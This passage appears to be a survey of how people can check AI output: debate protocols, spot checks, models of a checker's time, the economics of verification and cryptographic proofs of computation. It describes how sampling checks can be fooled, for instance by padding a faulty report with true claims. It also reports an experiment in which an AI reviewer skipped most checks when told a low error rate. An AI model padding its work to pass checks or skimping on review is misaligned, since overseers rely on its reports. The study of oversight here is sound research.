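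In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim and only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. If Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, Alice cannot identify a bad estimate, so the dishonest argument earns almost nothing.

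But Bob can also defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it, so an honest Alice is sure to win only with stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps to hold has ρ = 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

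The protocol's guarantee holds on average over a range of questions, not for each one. The computation Bob needs also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, and the bound for ten subclaims includes a factor of $2^{30}$, about a billion. The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of the way it defined stability, and three of the current authors found and corrected the mistake.

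### Debate query complexity

These protocols all limit the number of human judgments, but none gives the smallest number that could work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines a measure that does. Take a yes-or-no function f of an n-bit input x, which both debaters know. One debater argues that f(x) = 0 and the other that f(x) = 1, and they take turns writing bits. The judge may read any bits of the input and of what the debaters wrote, choosing each one based on those already read. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict every time, provided the honest debater plays well. The debaters may write any number of bits, and only those the judge reads count.

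A judge who reads ℓ bits one after another, using earlier bits to choose where to look next, can reach at most $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible inputs. If the answer depends on every one of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ is at least $\log_2 n$. For such an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20.

The upper limit comes from a technique called cross-examination. Suppose a Boolean circuit, a network of gates like those in the last section, computes f.

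1. Alice, who claims that the answer is 0, writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob, who claims that the answer is 1, either accepts this record or points to one gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, the value Alice gave for it and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, Bob wins. Bob also wins by pointing to the final gate if Alice gave it the value 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

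In the circuit "(a and b) or c" with a and b equal to 1 and c equal to 0, the true answer is 1, so Alice has to lie to claim it is 0. If she writes 0 for both gates, the "and" gate is wrong, because both its inputs are 1. If she writes 1 for the "and" gate and 0 for the "or" gate, the "or" gate is wrong. In any circuit, if the final value is false, at least one gate's value disagrees with its inputs, and Bob can point to that gate. When the true answer is 0, Alice can write every value correctly and Bob has nothing to point to.

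It takes $\log_2(\text{size})$ bits to name a gate, where size is the number of gates, and the judge reads three more bits to check that gate. The debate query complexity of f is therefore at most $\log_2(\text{size}) + 3$.

In the 2018 theorem, a polynomial-time judge reads the whole debate and computes a verdict. If Alice also writes out that computation gate by gate, and Bob points to one mistake in it, the number of bits the judge reads falls from polynomial to logarithmic in n. Conversely, if a judge reads at most $a\log_2 n$ bits, only about $n^a$ positions in the debate can affect the verdict, so the debaters can drop the rest, and a polynomial-size table can describe everything the judge might do. Together, these arguments prove that the problems with logarithmic debate query complexity are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only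 on the length of the input. Letting the judge make random choices would save little, since a judge who may err a third of the time still needs to read at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs "around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem, but that figure is the lower limit. If the judge's own computation takes $n^2$ gates, the cross-examination bound is 43 bits, and for $n^3$ gates it is 63. Both are still small, and it would be very hard to show that any natural problem needs many more than 20, because if a problem in NP needed even $\log_2 n + 6$ bits, about 26 for this input, its circuits would need at least $8n$ gates. The best lower bound proved for circuits of this type is about $5n$.

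### Reading 33 bits of a billion

For a circuit of $2^{30}$ gates, Alice writes about 1.07 billion bits, and the judge reads at most 33 bits in total from her text and Bob's reply. If the circuit were a thousand times larger, that limit would rise by ten bits.

The theorem assumes a judge who never misreads any of those 33 bits. Suppose a person misreads each bit independently 1% of the time. The chance of at least one misreading is $1 - 0.99^{33}$, or about 28%. If Alice has lied about a single gate, one wrong bit in the gate's number sends the judge to a different gate, which looks fine. The judge therefore misses the lie about 27% of the time. If Alice has told the truth, going to the wrong gate does no harm. Only a misreading of the last three bits can cause a false alarm, which happens less than 3% of the time. Software could easily copy the gate number without mistakes, which would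 cut the miss rate to 3% or less.

A person would also need to know which kind of gate has that number and where its inputs come from. The theorem assumes that everyone already knows the circuit, so its count leaves out the work of looking it up. A table of the wiring for $2^{30}$ gates would take about eight gigabytes. This is no problem when software has generated the circuit from a program that everyone accepts. For a question such as whether a research plan is safe, nobody has a circuit, and people would first have to agree on how to break the question into steps. If the breakdown leaves out a consideration, Alice can fill in every step correctly and still be wrong about the plan.

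The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob does not need it in the example with $2^{30}$ gates, since a computer can recompute the whole circuit in about a second. But the result for PSPACE/poly depends on it, because the debaters may need exponentially long calculations to find their moves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the debaters have realistic limits, a setting in which obfuscated arguments are a problem.

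Bits and person-hours differ most because a bit may stand for a human judgment, and some judgments are much harder than others. In a debate over a code change, the dispute might narrow to whether the production system runs the library version that the documentation describes, which a person could look up in a minute. Irving and colleagues imagined a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Even if the debaters narrow their dispute to one inference, it may involve concepts the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems right, and did not know whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. Later experiments have tested this with human judges.

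### Spot checks and arguments that tolerate errors

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that debate's requirement of two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, will be met. They study what a checker can do with a single untrusted system. A 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that no efficient checking method works for every computation that relies on black-box judgments, because a result may depend on every judgment being right. Chen and colleagues therefore require that the result stay the same when a fraction ε of the judgments changes. The number of judgments a person must check then grows in proportion to 1/ε.

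If more than 1% of the judgments an AI system reports are false, a random sample of 300 will include a false one about 95% of the time. If the share is 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of 3,000. The rest of the protocol makes the AI system prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

Chen and colleagues argue that the condition is natural because human judgment is already unreliable, and that people can often meet it by asking several raters. This protects against raters' stray errors but not against a single real fault. Their opening example is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars. If only one clause in 1,000 is bad, sampling clauses would usually miss it.

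*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) brings the same idea back to debate between two systems, Alice and Bob. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and marks each as true or false. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on these marks, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities given by a short calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

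Suppose a conclusion holds if a majority of the papers in a field support it, and Alice claims that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, Alice must have wrongly marked at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. A random pick from the papers she marked therefore finds a wrong one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. If Alice instead claims 50 papers out of 99, one wrong mark could overturn the result, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

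The sensitivity ρ is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If every split has sensitivity at most ρ and there are d rounds, a false answer loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this bound is 1/64, so about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, are enough to catch a false answer 95% of the time. A full check of three rounds with 99 subclaims each would cover 970,299 final claims. At ten rounds the same formula gives more than three million debates, so the saving depends on keeping the number of rounds small.

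Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. When every split has sensitivity at least 4 over three rounds and the final questions are all different, any such method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 queries, counting an honest Bob's own predictions of what people would say. Their protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because it works for each individual question and makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. It covers the same class of stable arguments, and the judge still never errs.

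### When the verifier makes mistakes

In all the work above, human judgments define what is correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc instead assume that a claim is true or false whatever the human verifier thinks, and that the verifier may carry out a check wrongly.

The main example is an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. The claim amounts to J requirements, for instance that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round the organiser draws one requirement at random and compares the system's answer with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check finds it with probability at least 1/J, so the schedule passes that check with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J.

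If the organiser executes each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by $1/\bar q$. The organiser accepts when the evidence reaches 1/δ and rejects after a single failed check. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, no matter how the AI system adapts its answers. The 1/δ threshold sets a minimum length for the review. The review also has a maximum length, because each round gives the organiser another chance to fail a true claim by mistake. If the AI system always answers adequately, the organiser accepts a true claim after n rounds with probability at least $c^n$.

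Suppose the organiser wants to accept at most 5% of bad schedules and at least 90% of good ones. The table gives the number of rounds needed to meet these targets, calculated from the formulas. The second column is for 20 requirements, one of them violated, and the third is for a more powerful check that exposes a false claim half the time.

| Chance of executing a check correctly | Fewest rounds, 1-in-20 check | Fewest rounds, 1-in-2 check | Most rounds |
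|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 62 | 5 | 2 |
| 99% | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 59 | 5 | 105 |

At 95% accuracy, no review length meets both targets. At 99%, the powerful check works, but the schedule check doesn't work unless the organiser makes fewer than about one mistake in 560 checks. Repeating each failed check, as a real organiser would, should relax the maximum considerably, although the model doesn't include this.

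The schedule example also shows that random sampling saves no work when there is only one fault. An organiser who read the whole list would make 20 checks, a third of the number the rule demands. For longer lists, the rule still needs about three times as many draws as there are requirements. An opponent who pointed to the conflict, as in debate, would save the organiser a lot of work.

Some tasks do have powerful checks. To check the product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector, which takes much less arithmetic than redoing the product and exposes an error at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues give an example with assumed values for mental load in which five such checks meet both targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. But splitting a review into more checks leaves less effort for each and tires the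 reviewer. In a 2020 experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, judges who each saw one step of an argument disagreed widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Everything in the table depends on c, which has to be determined for each application. The value of c must also hold for any answer the AI system gives, including a misleading one, so timing people on honest answers would probably overstate it. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues used language models in both roles, on two sets of difficult exam questions, so they don't show how often a person gets a check wrong.

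## Models of a checker with limited time and attention

The protocols in the last section reduce checking to a few judgments, but they take the quality of each judgment as given. A person can spend thirty seconds or an hour on a judgment, and usually catches more faults with more time. To decide how much time a judgment is worth, a checker needs an estimate of how the chance of catching a fault rises with time.

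### The detection curve

A detection curve gives the probability of finding a fault that is present, as a function of the time spent looking. The simplest one assumes that a fault the checker has not yet found is equally likely to turn up in any minute. If finding it takes k minutes on average, the chance of having found it after V minutes is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/k}.$$

With k = 5, the chance of finding a given fault is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. In each further five minutes the checker finds 63% of the remaining faults, so the gains shrink but never reach zero.

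The formula comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. Koopman later worked out how to divide a limited amount of searching among several places. The searcher should skip places where the target is unlikely to be, and search each of the others until the chance that the target is still hidden there has fallen to the same level in all of them.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models workers who hand tasks to an AI system, extends this curve to several rounds of checking. If the rounds are independent and share the effort equally, the chance of detection depends only on the total effort, not on the number of rounds. With k = 5, three four-minute rounds together find a fault 91% of the time, the same as one twelve-minute round.

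### How long a sensible checker looks

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applied Koopman's result to people who check AI drafts. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. In the model, a share q of drafts contain a fault. Repairing a fault that the checker finds costs R minutes, and a fault that escapes costs c minutes later, often to somebody else. The expected cost of checking for V minutes is

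$$V + q\left[s(V)\,R + (1 - s(V))\,c\right].$$

One more minute of looking costs a minute. It also adds about $\frac{q}{k}e^{-V/k}$ to the chance of finding a fault, and each find saves c − R minutes. The checker should stop when the expected saving from another minute has fallen to one minute, which happens at

$$V^* = k \ln \frac{q(c-R)}{k}.$$

Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped fault means ten hours of lost time. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the first minute of checking saves nearly eleven minutes on average, and the best total checking time is about 12 minutes. If the share of faulty drafts is below k/(c − R), or about 0.85%, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute on average, and the checker should accept drafts unread. The table gives results for other error rates, calculated from the formula.

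| Faulty drafts | Best checking time | Chance of missing a fault that is present | Faulty drafts accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 2.8% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 28% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 100% | 5 |

### Faster but not cleaner

The last column stays at 8.5 until checking stops, because a sensible checker spends less time on each draft as the generator improves, and the higher miss rate exactly cancels the drop in faulty drafts. Cutting the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the same number of faulty drafts gets through. A miss rate measured on one generator's work may therefore not apply to another's.

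Easier checking reduces errors in the accepted work. If better references or tests halve k to 2.5 minutes, the number of faulty drafts accepted falls to about 4.2 per 1,000, and the best checking time at a 10% error rate falls to about 8 minutes. Higher stakes also reduce errors, because they justify longer checking.

A person can safely stop checking only if they know that the error rate is below 0.85%. Lijo calculates that establishing this with 95% confidence takes 352 consecutive drafts without a fault. The person has to audit each draft thoroughly, because a quick look that finds nothing is weak evidence that the draft has no faults.

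### Misplaced trust

Suppose that 10% of drafts are faulty but the checker believes that only 1% are. The checker then spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3. The shorter check and the skipped repairs together save about 12 minutes per draft. But 85 faulty drafts per 1,000 get through instead of 8.5, which adds about 46 minutes per draft later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Anyone who times only the checker will record a gain, which is one reason Lijo re-analysed published claims of time saved.

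A checker loses much less by overestimating the error rate than by underestimating it. One who believes that 10% of drafts are faulty when only 1% are loses about seven minutes per draft. In general, the loss is $k(m - 1 - \ln m)$ minutes, where $m$ is the true error rate divided by the believed rate, as long as the checker still does some checking.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. In the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error counted as a loss of ten hours, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty.

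When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was more abrupt than the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. It checked nothing in three out of four reviews at a 2% error rate, and always checked every line at 10% and above. A single lookup caught 32% of planted errors, so partial checks would have had some value.

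In another part of the test, 30% of the briefs were faulty but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, none did. By the time values in the prompt, the understated rate saved 21 minutes per brief but added 135 minutes later. An added instruction to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% rate was unverified and then made no lookups.

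Lijo acknowledges that the test gives no direct evidence about people. The prompt supplied the costs and the error rate, which people have to guess. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, but people can overlook an error in front of them. The samples at low error rates contained at most one faulty brief, so the test cannot show whether a checker becomes careless when faults are rare. The prediction that better generators leave the number of escaped faults unchanged has not been tested on people. Lijo fixed the hypotheses before the main run but did not submit them to an outside registry. Claude helped run the experiment and draft the paper.

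### Other detection curves

The exact formulas depend on the exponential curve. Lijo tried alternatives in which the rate of finding faults rises or falls with time, and the checking time stopped following the logarithm of the error rate. Suppose the checker still finds 63% of faults in the first five minutes, but finds obvious faults at once and takes much longer to find the rest (a Weibull curve with shape 0.5). With Lijo's costs, the best checker then lets through about 24 faulty drafts per 1,000 when 10% are faulty and about 11 when 2% are, so with this curve a better generator does reduce the number that get through.

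If the checker has to understand the draft before finding anything, the rate of finding faults rises with time instead. With shape 2, the corresponding figures are about 2.2 and 3.1 per 1,000, so a better generator leaves slightly more faults in the accepted work. A particular checker may also be unable to see some faults, however long they look, and then escapes can't fall below a fixed share of the faults the generator makes. The result about misplaced trust holds for any detection curve. Lijo proves that a checker who believes the error rate is lower never checks for longer and never catches more faults.

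Lijo's model also leaves out false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a human checker who sees a noisy measurement of a fault's size and limits false alarms to a fixed rate. Evidence from the person's inspection steps adds to evidence from an automated checker. Suppose that, on the person's evidence alone, a fault stands out by two standard deviations of the noise. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the person misses 36% of faults. Allowing 20% false alarms cuts the misses to 12%. If an automated checker adds three times as much evidence as the person's, the miss rate at 5% false alarms falls below 1%, but it returns to 36% whenever the automated checker fails.

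### Checking part of an artifact

A checker with too little time for the whole artifact can check a sample. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, two of them wrong, and the checker examines 20 at random. The chance that both wrong claims fall outside the sample is

$$\frac{180 \times 179}{200 \times 199} \approx 81\%.$$

To have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong claim, the checker would need to examine 155.

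*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) examines how far a reader should trust a report that passes such a check. If half of all reports are sound and the other half contain two wrong claims, a pass on 20 of 200 claims raises the probability that the report is sound from 50% to only 55%. A pass is weaker evidence when the report is longer. With five checks, a report with two wrong claims passes 22% of the time if it has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. A generator could therefore make a faulty report more likely to pass by padding it with true statements.

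If the number of wrong claims stays at two regardless of a report's length, a reader has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be 80% confident in a report that passes. If errors instead make up a fixed share of the claims, a sample of fixed size works nearly as well for longer reports. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed their formulas on artifacts assembled from claims that people had already labelled. The experiment used those labels as a perfect checker, so it does not measure human error.

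Checking every claim briefly can catch more errors than checking a sample carefully. Suppose two of 200 claims are wrong, the checker has an hour, and the time needed to find a fault in a wrong claim is exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute. Spending three minutes on each of 20 randomly chosen claims misses both errors about 82% of the time. Spending 18 seconds on each of the 200 claims misses both only about 55% of the time, because the first seconds spent on a claim are the most productive. But if verifying a claim means opening a source and reading a page, 18 seconds achieve nothing, and the careful sample is better.

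When sound work is rare, most accepted work can be unsound even if the check makes few mistakes. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and learn from those that pass. Suppose the check accepts every sound candidate and 1% of the unsound ones. If one candidate in ten is a sound new discovery, about 8% of accepted work is unsound. Once the easy discoveries are gone and only one candidate in 1,000 is sound, 91% of accepted work is unsound. The paper concludes that the tolerable rate of false acceptance has to shrink as new discoveries become rarer.

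### Asking several judges

If each judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three judges are wrong is $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$, or 2.8%. With five judges, the chance of a wrong majority is 0.9%. Using three or five judges takes three or five times as many person-hours as using one.

Suppose each of three judges errs 10% of the time. If they always err together, for example because the same misleading passage fools them all, their majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time. Even partly shared errors remove most of the gain from voting. If half of each judge's errors come from a cause that affects everyone, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring that below 5%. Judges who read the same persuasive argument, or who trained in the same place, may well share errors in this way.

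Majority voting also suits verdicts better than searches for faults. If three people each independently miss a fault 10% of the time, at least one of them finds it 99.9% of the time, but a majority finds it only 97.2% of the time. Acting on any single objection catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. If each person independently objects to 10% of sound artifacts, at least one of the three will object to 27% of them.

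### When producing costs less than reading

The total effort of generating an artifact, including the time a person spends requesting it, can fall below the effort of checking it thoroughly enough for its intended use. The check-to-do ratio doesn't show when this happens, because it compares checking with the time a skilled person needs to produce the artifact.

Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report and two hours to check one. The ratio of checking time to writing time is 0.2, and one checker can keep up with five writers. If an AI system produces the report from five minutes of the analyst's time, at negligible computing cost, the ratio of checking to unaided writing is still 0.2. But checking now takes 24 times as long as requesting a report, so one person requesting reports can keep 24 checkers busy. If fewer are available, reports pile up unread or get less scrutiny.

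The crossing point depends on the stakes. In Lijo's example, raising the time lost to an escaped fault from 10 hours to 100 lengthens the best check from 12 minutes to 24. A draft that takes 15 minutes to produce would therefore take longer to check than to produce in the riskier use, but not in the safer one.

Checking also limits the total time saved. The analyst who checks every report in full spends at least 125 minutes on each instead of 600, a speed-up of at most 4.8 times, however capable the generator. Lijo compares this limit to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speed-up of the whole.

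### Two cost curves for an economy

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu apply this comparison to all the tasks in an economy. In the simplified version of their model, they rank tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest). Automating task i costs $i/K$, where K measures computing power and reusable knowledge. Verifying the result costs

$$w\,\frac{t_i}{S},$$

where w is the wage, $t_i$ is how long it takes for the truth about the outcome to emerge, and S is the checker's accumulated experience. For a compiler error, $t_i$ is a few milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget B.

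As K grows, automation spreads to every task, but verification covers only tasks for which $t_i$ is below BS/w. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". The zone can also grow if people lose experience. In the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If AI systems take over half the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves and verification costs twice as much at the same wage.

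Catalini, Hui and Wu measure the danger by a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI systems can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This measure can mislead, because if AI systems can do one half of all tasks and people can verify only the other half, the gap is zero although nobody can verify any of the automated work. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge this and say that the share of tasks that are automated but unverified drives the risk.

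The main objection to the paper is that it assumes the widening gap without measuring it. It takes the growth of computing power, the wage and the verification budget as given and does not estimate how quickly the cost of verification is changing. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs for checking as "fixed by biology". In the model, however, better monitoring tools can shorten $t_i$ and training can raise S, so whether the gap widens depends on how fast $t_i$ and S change compared with computing power. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, found the paper full of interesting ideas but thought the formal economics seemed to be there "for the performance of theory". He also suspected that AI had written parts of it, but said there was no real way to know.

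### Human effort and the size of the task

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang models a single task as E decisions. The AI system cannot guess what the person wants for a fraction ν of them, so the person has to specify those. The person also spends a fixed average effort per decision on verifying, on correcting and on dividing up the work. Total human effort is

$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E,$$

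which is the linear growth described in the first section. In Liang's simulations with 30% of decisions novel, a stronger AI system cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. Lijo's formula gives nearly linear growth for checking alone. If doubling the length of a draft doubles k and raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 19%, the best checking time goes from 12.3 minutes to 24.2.

Liang reaches the same growth rate by considering errors that build up over many steps. An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person has to check every 22 steps. A task of 1,000 steps then needs about 45 checks, compared with 250 at 95% reliability per step and four or five at 99.9%. The number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task in all three cases, but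 for a task of a given length, it depends far more on the reliability per step than on the growth rate.

Checking during a task can save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checks during tasks of 8 to 16 steps with a single check at the end, and found that the earlier checks cut completion time by 13.5% on average. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

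The main objection to Liang's model is that it assumes proportional growth from the start. He concedes this and calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping". If every decision takes the same average effort, the total must be proportional to the number of decisions, and the simulations can only reproduce that assumption. He also predicts that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or does not grow at all, and he calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong. It would fail if AI systems learned during a task. For example, if the chance of needing help on the t-th decision were 1/t, a person would answer about five questions over 100 decisions and about ten over 10,000.

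The verification term is open to a similar objection, because Liang assumes that any meaningful check has to inspect some fixed fraction of the output. This is right when a long output contains only a few faults and the checker samples it at random, but wrong if an opposing AI system can point to the faulty step, as in debate, or if software can run the check.

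## What machine checking costs, and what people must still read

Liang's prediction that human effort grows with the size of the output fails when software can do the checking. Two technologies make this possible for some kinds of work. A cryptographic proof of computation lets a checker confirm that a program ran correctly without running it again. A formal proof is a mathematical argument detailed enough for a small program to check every step. Both can take a lot of work to produce, and both still require a person to read something.

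### How a short proof replaces a re-run

In the cross-examination protocol described earlier, one debater writes down the value of every gate in a circuit and the other points to a mistake. A checker without an opponent could inspect gates at random, but would almost always miss a single wrong gate among a billion. Cryptographic proofs avoid this by requiring the prover, the machine that ran the program, to encode its record so that any mistake affects nearly the whole encoding.

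Polynomials let a checker very likely catch a single changed entry in a long record with one random comparison. Suppose the true record is 3, 5, 2 and 7, and a cheating prover changes the 7 to 8. Comparing the two records at one random position exposes the change one time in four. The checker can instead treat the numbers as coefficients, which gives $3+5x+2x^2+7x^3$ and $3+5x+2x^2+8x^3$, and do the arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only remainders after division by 101. The polynomials differ by $x^3$, which is zero only at $x=0$, so comparing them at one random point exposes the change 100 times out of 101. For records with a billion entries, two different polynomials agree on fewer than a billion points, so if the checker picks from $2^{124}$ points, one comparison misses the difference with probability below $2^{-94}$.

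A real checker has no true record to compare against. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, describe the procedure it follows instead:

1. The checker and the prover both translate the program into a circuit.
2. The prover runs the program and records every intermediate value.
3. The prover encodes the record. In many systems it also commits to the encoding, which means sending a short fingerprint that would expose any later change.
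4. The checker asks for the encoding's values at a few random places and tests whether they are consistent.

The rule that every gate's output follows from its inputs becomes an equation between polynomials, and the checker tests that equation at random points. The prover must not know the points in advance, or it could prepare false answers that pass the test. The checker does far less work than the verifier in the definition of NP, which reads the whole certificate.

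### From unusable theory to working systems

The PCP theorem, which underlies these proofs, dates from the early 1990s. It implies that a checker needs to read only three randomly chosen bits of a suitably encoded proof. But according to Walfish and Blumberg, generating and checking a proof with the early constructions would have taken thousands of years and more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe.

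From about 2007 theorists found much simpler constructions, and several research groups turned them into software. For their 2015 survey, Walfish and Blumberg's group timed these systems on the multiplication of two 128 × 128 matrices of 64-bit numbers. An exact multiplication on the checker's own machine took 103 milliseconds. Checking a proof took 10 milliseconds with a system called Pinocchio and 26 with one called Zaatar. Both systems also needed a long setup for each new program. If the setup takes time S, running the program locally takes L and checking one proof takes v, the checker saves time after

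$$N = \frac{S}{L-v}$$

runs. For Pinocchio and Zaatar, N was in the thousands. For TinyRAM, which handled a wider range of programs, Walfish and Blumberg extrapolated a break-even point of 265 million runs.

With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the local multiplication took only 3.5 milliseconds. Every system needed longer than that to check a proof, so no number of runs would have made up for the setup. Checking compares better on larger matrices, because multiplication time grows with the cube of the matrix's width and checking time only with its square. If both trends held exactly, Pinocchio's check, which took 10 milliseconds, would become faster than the multiplication at a width of about 370. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys", mainly because the prover took orders of magnitude longer than the program itself.

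### Proving blocks in real time

A proof is more valuable when many people would otherwise repeat the same computation. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, thousands of computers re-run every new block of transactions to check it. Developers have therefore built provers called zkVMs, which prove that a simulated processor ran a program correctly, so they can handle any program compiled for that processor.

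In 2025 the company Succinct claimed to be the first to prove a block within the 12 seconds between blocks. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* reports that the proof took 10.8 seconds and was 1 MB long, for a computation of more than 600 million processor cycles. An ordinary processor runs that many cycles in a fraction of a second. That July the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set targets for provers, including proving at least 99% of blocks within 10 seconds and keeping proofs under 300 KiB.

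zkVMs met the speed target within months. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reported in December that proving time had dropped from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost by a factor of 45, and that zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware. In July 2026, OpenVM's developers published figures for a preview version of their zkVM running on four consumer graphics processors (GPUs). Proofs took 5.0 seconds on average over 7,200 blocks, and 99% took at most 9.7 seconds (Sun, 2026, *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*). Checking such a proof takes milliseconds, even on a cheap hobbyist computer, according to the forum post *Scaling the L1 to Gigagas with Real-Time Proving*.

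The security of these systems has been less stable than their speed. Many relied on unproven mathematical conjectures, and researchers have since disproved some of them. Kadianakis writes that a proof system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make a forgery about a million times easier. The Foundation now asks for proven security, with a target of 128 bits by the end of 2026.

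### Proofs that an AI model produced an answer

People who use an AI model over the internet can't see which model answered them. The provider might have switched to a smaller model or compressed it more than advertised. A cryptographic proof can show that a specific model, identified by a fingerprint of its weights (the numbers it learned in training), produced a given answer to a given prompt.

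The proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one prompt. Its proof for a model with seven billion weights was 183 kB long and took 2.4 seconds to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a prover has to account for every intermediate value, in a kind of arithmetic that AI hardware is not built for. Proving a single training step on a seven-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the prover has to work through the model one layer at a time.

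The overhead has since fallen for some systems. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports proving a 4,096-token sequence (a token is a word or part of a word) from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. These are the developer's own measurements. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so running it took about two seconds. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on a single processor core, longer than re-running the model on the GPU.

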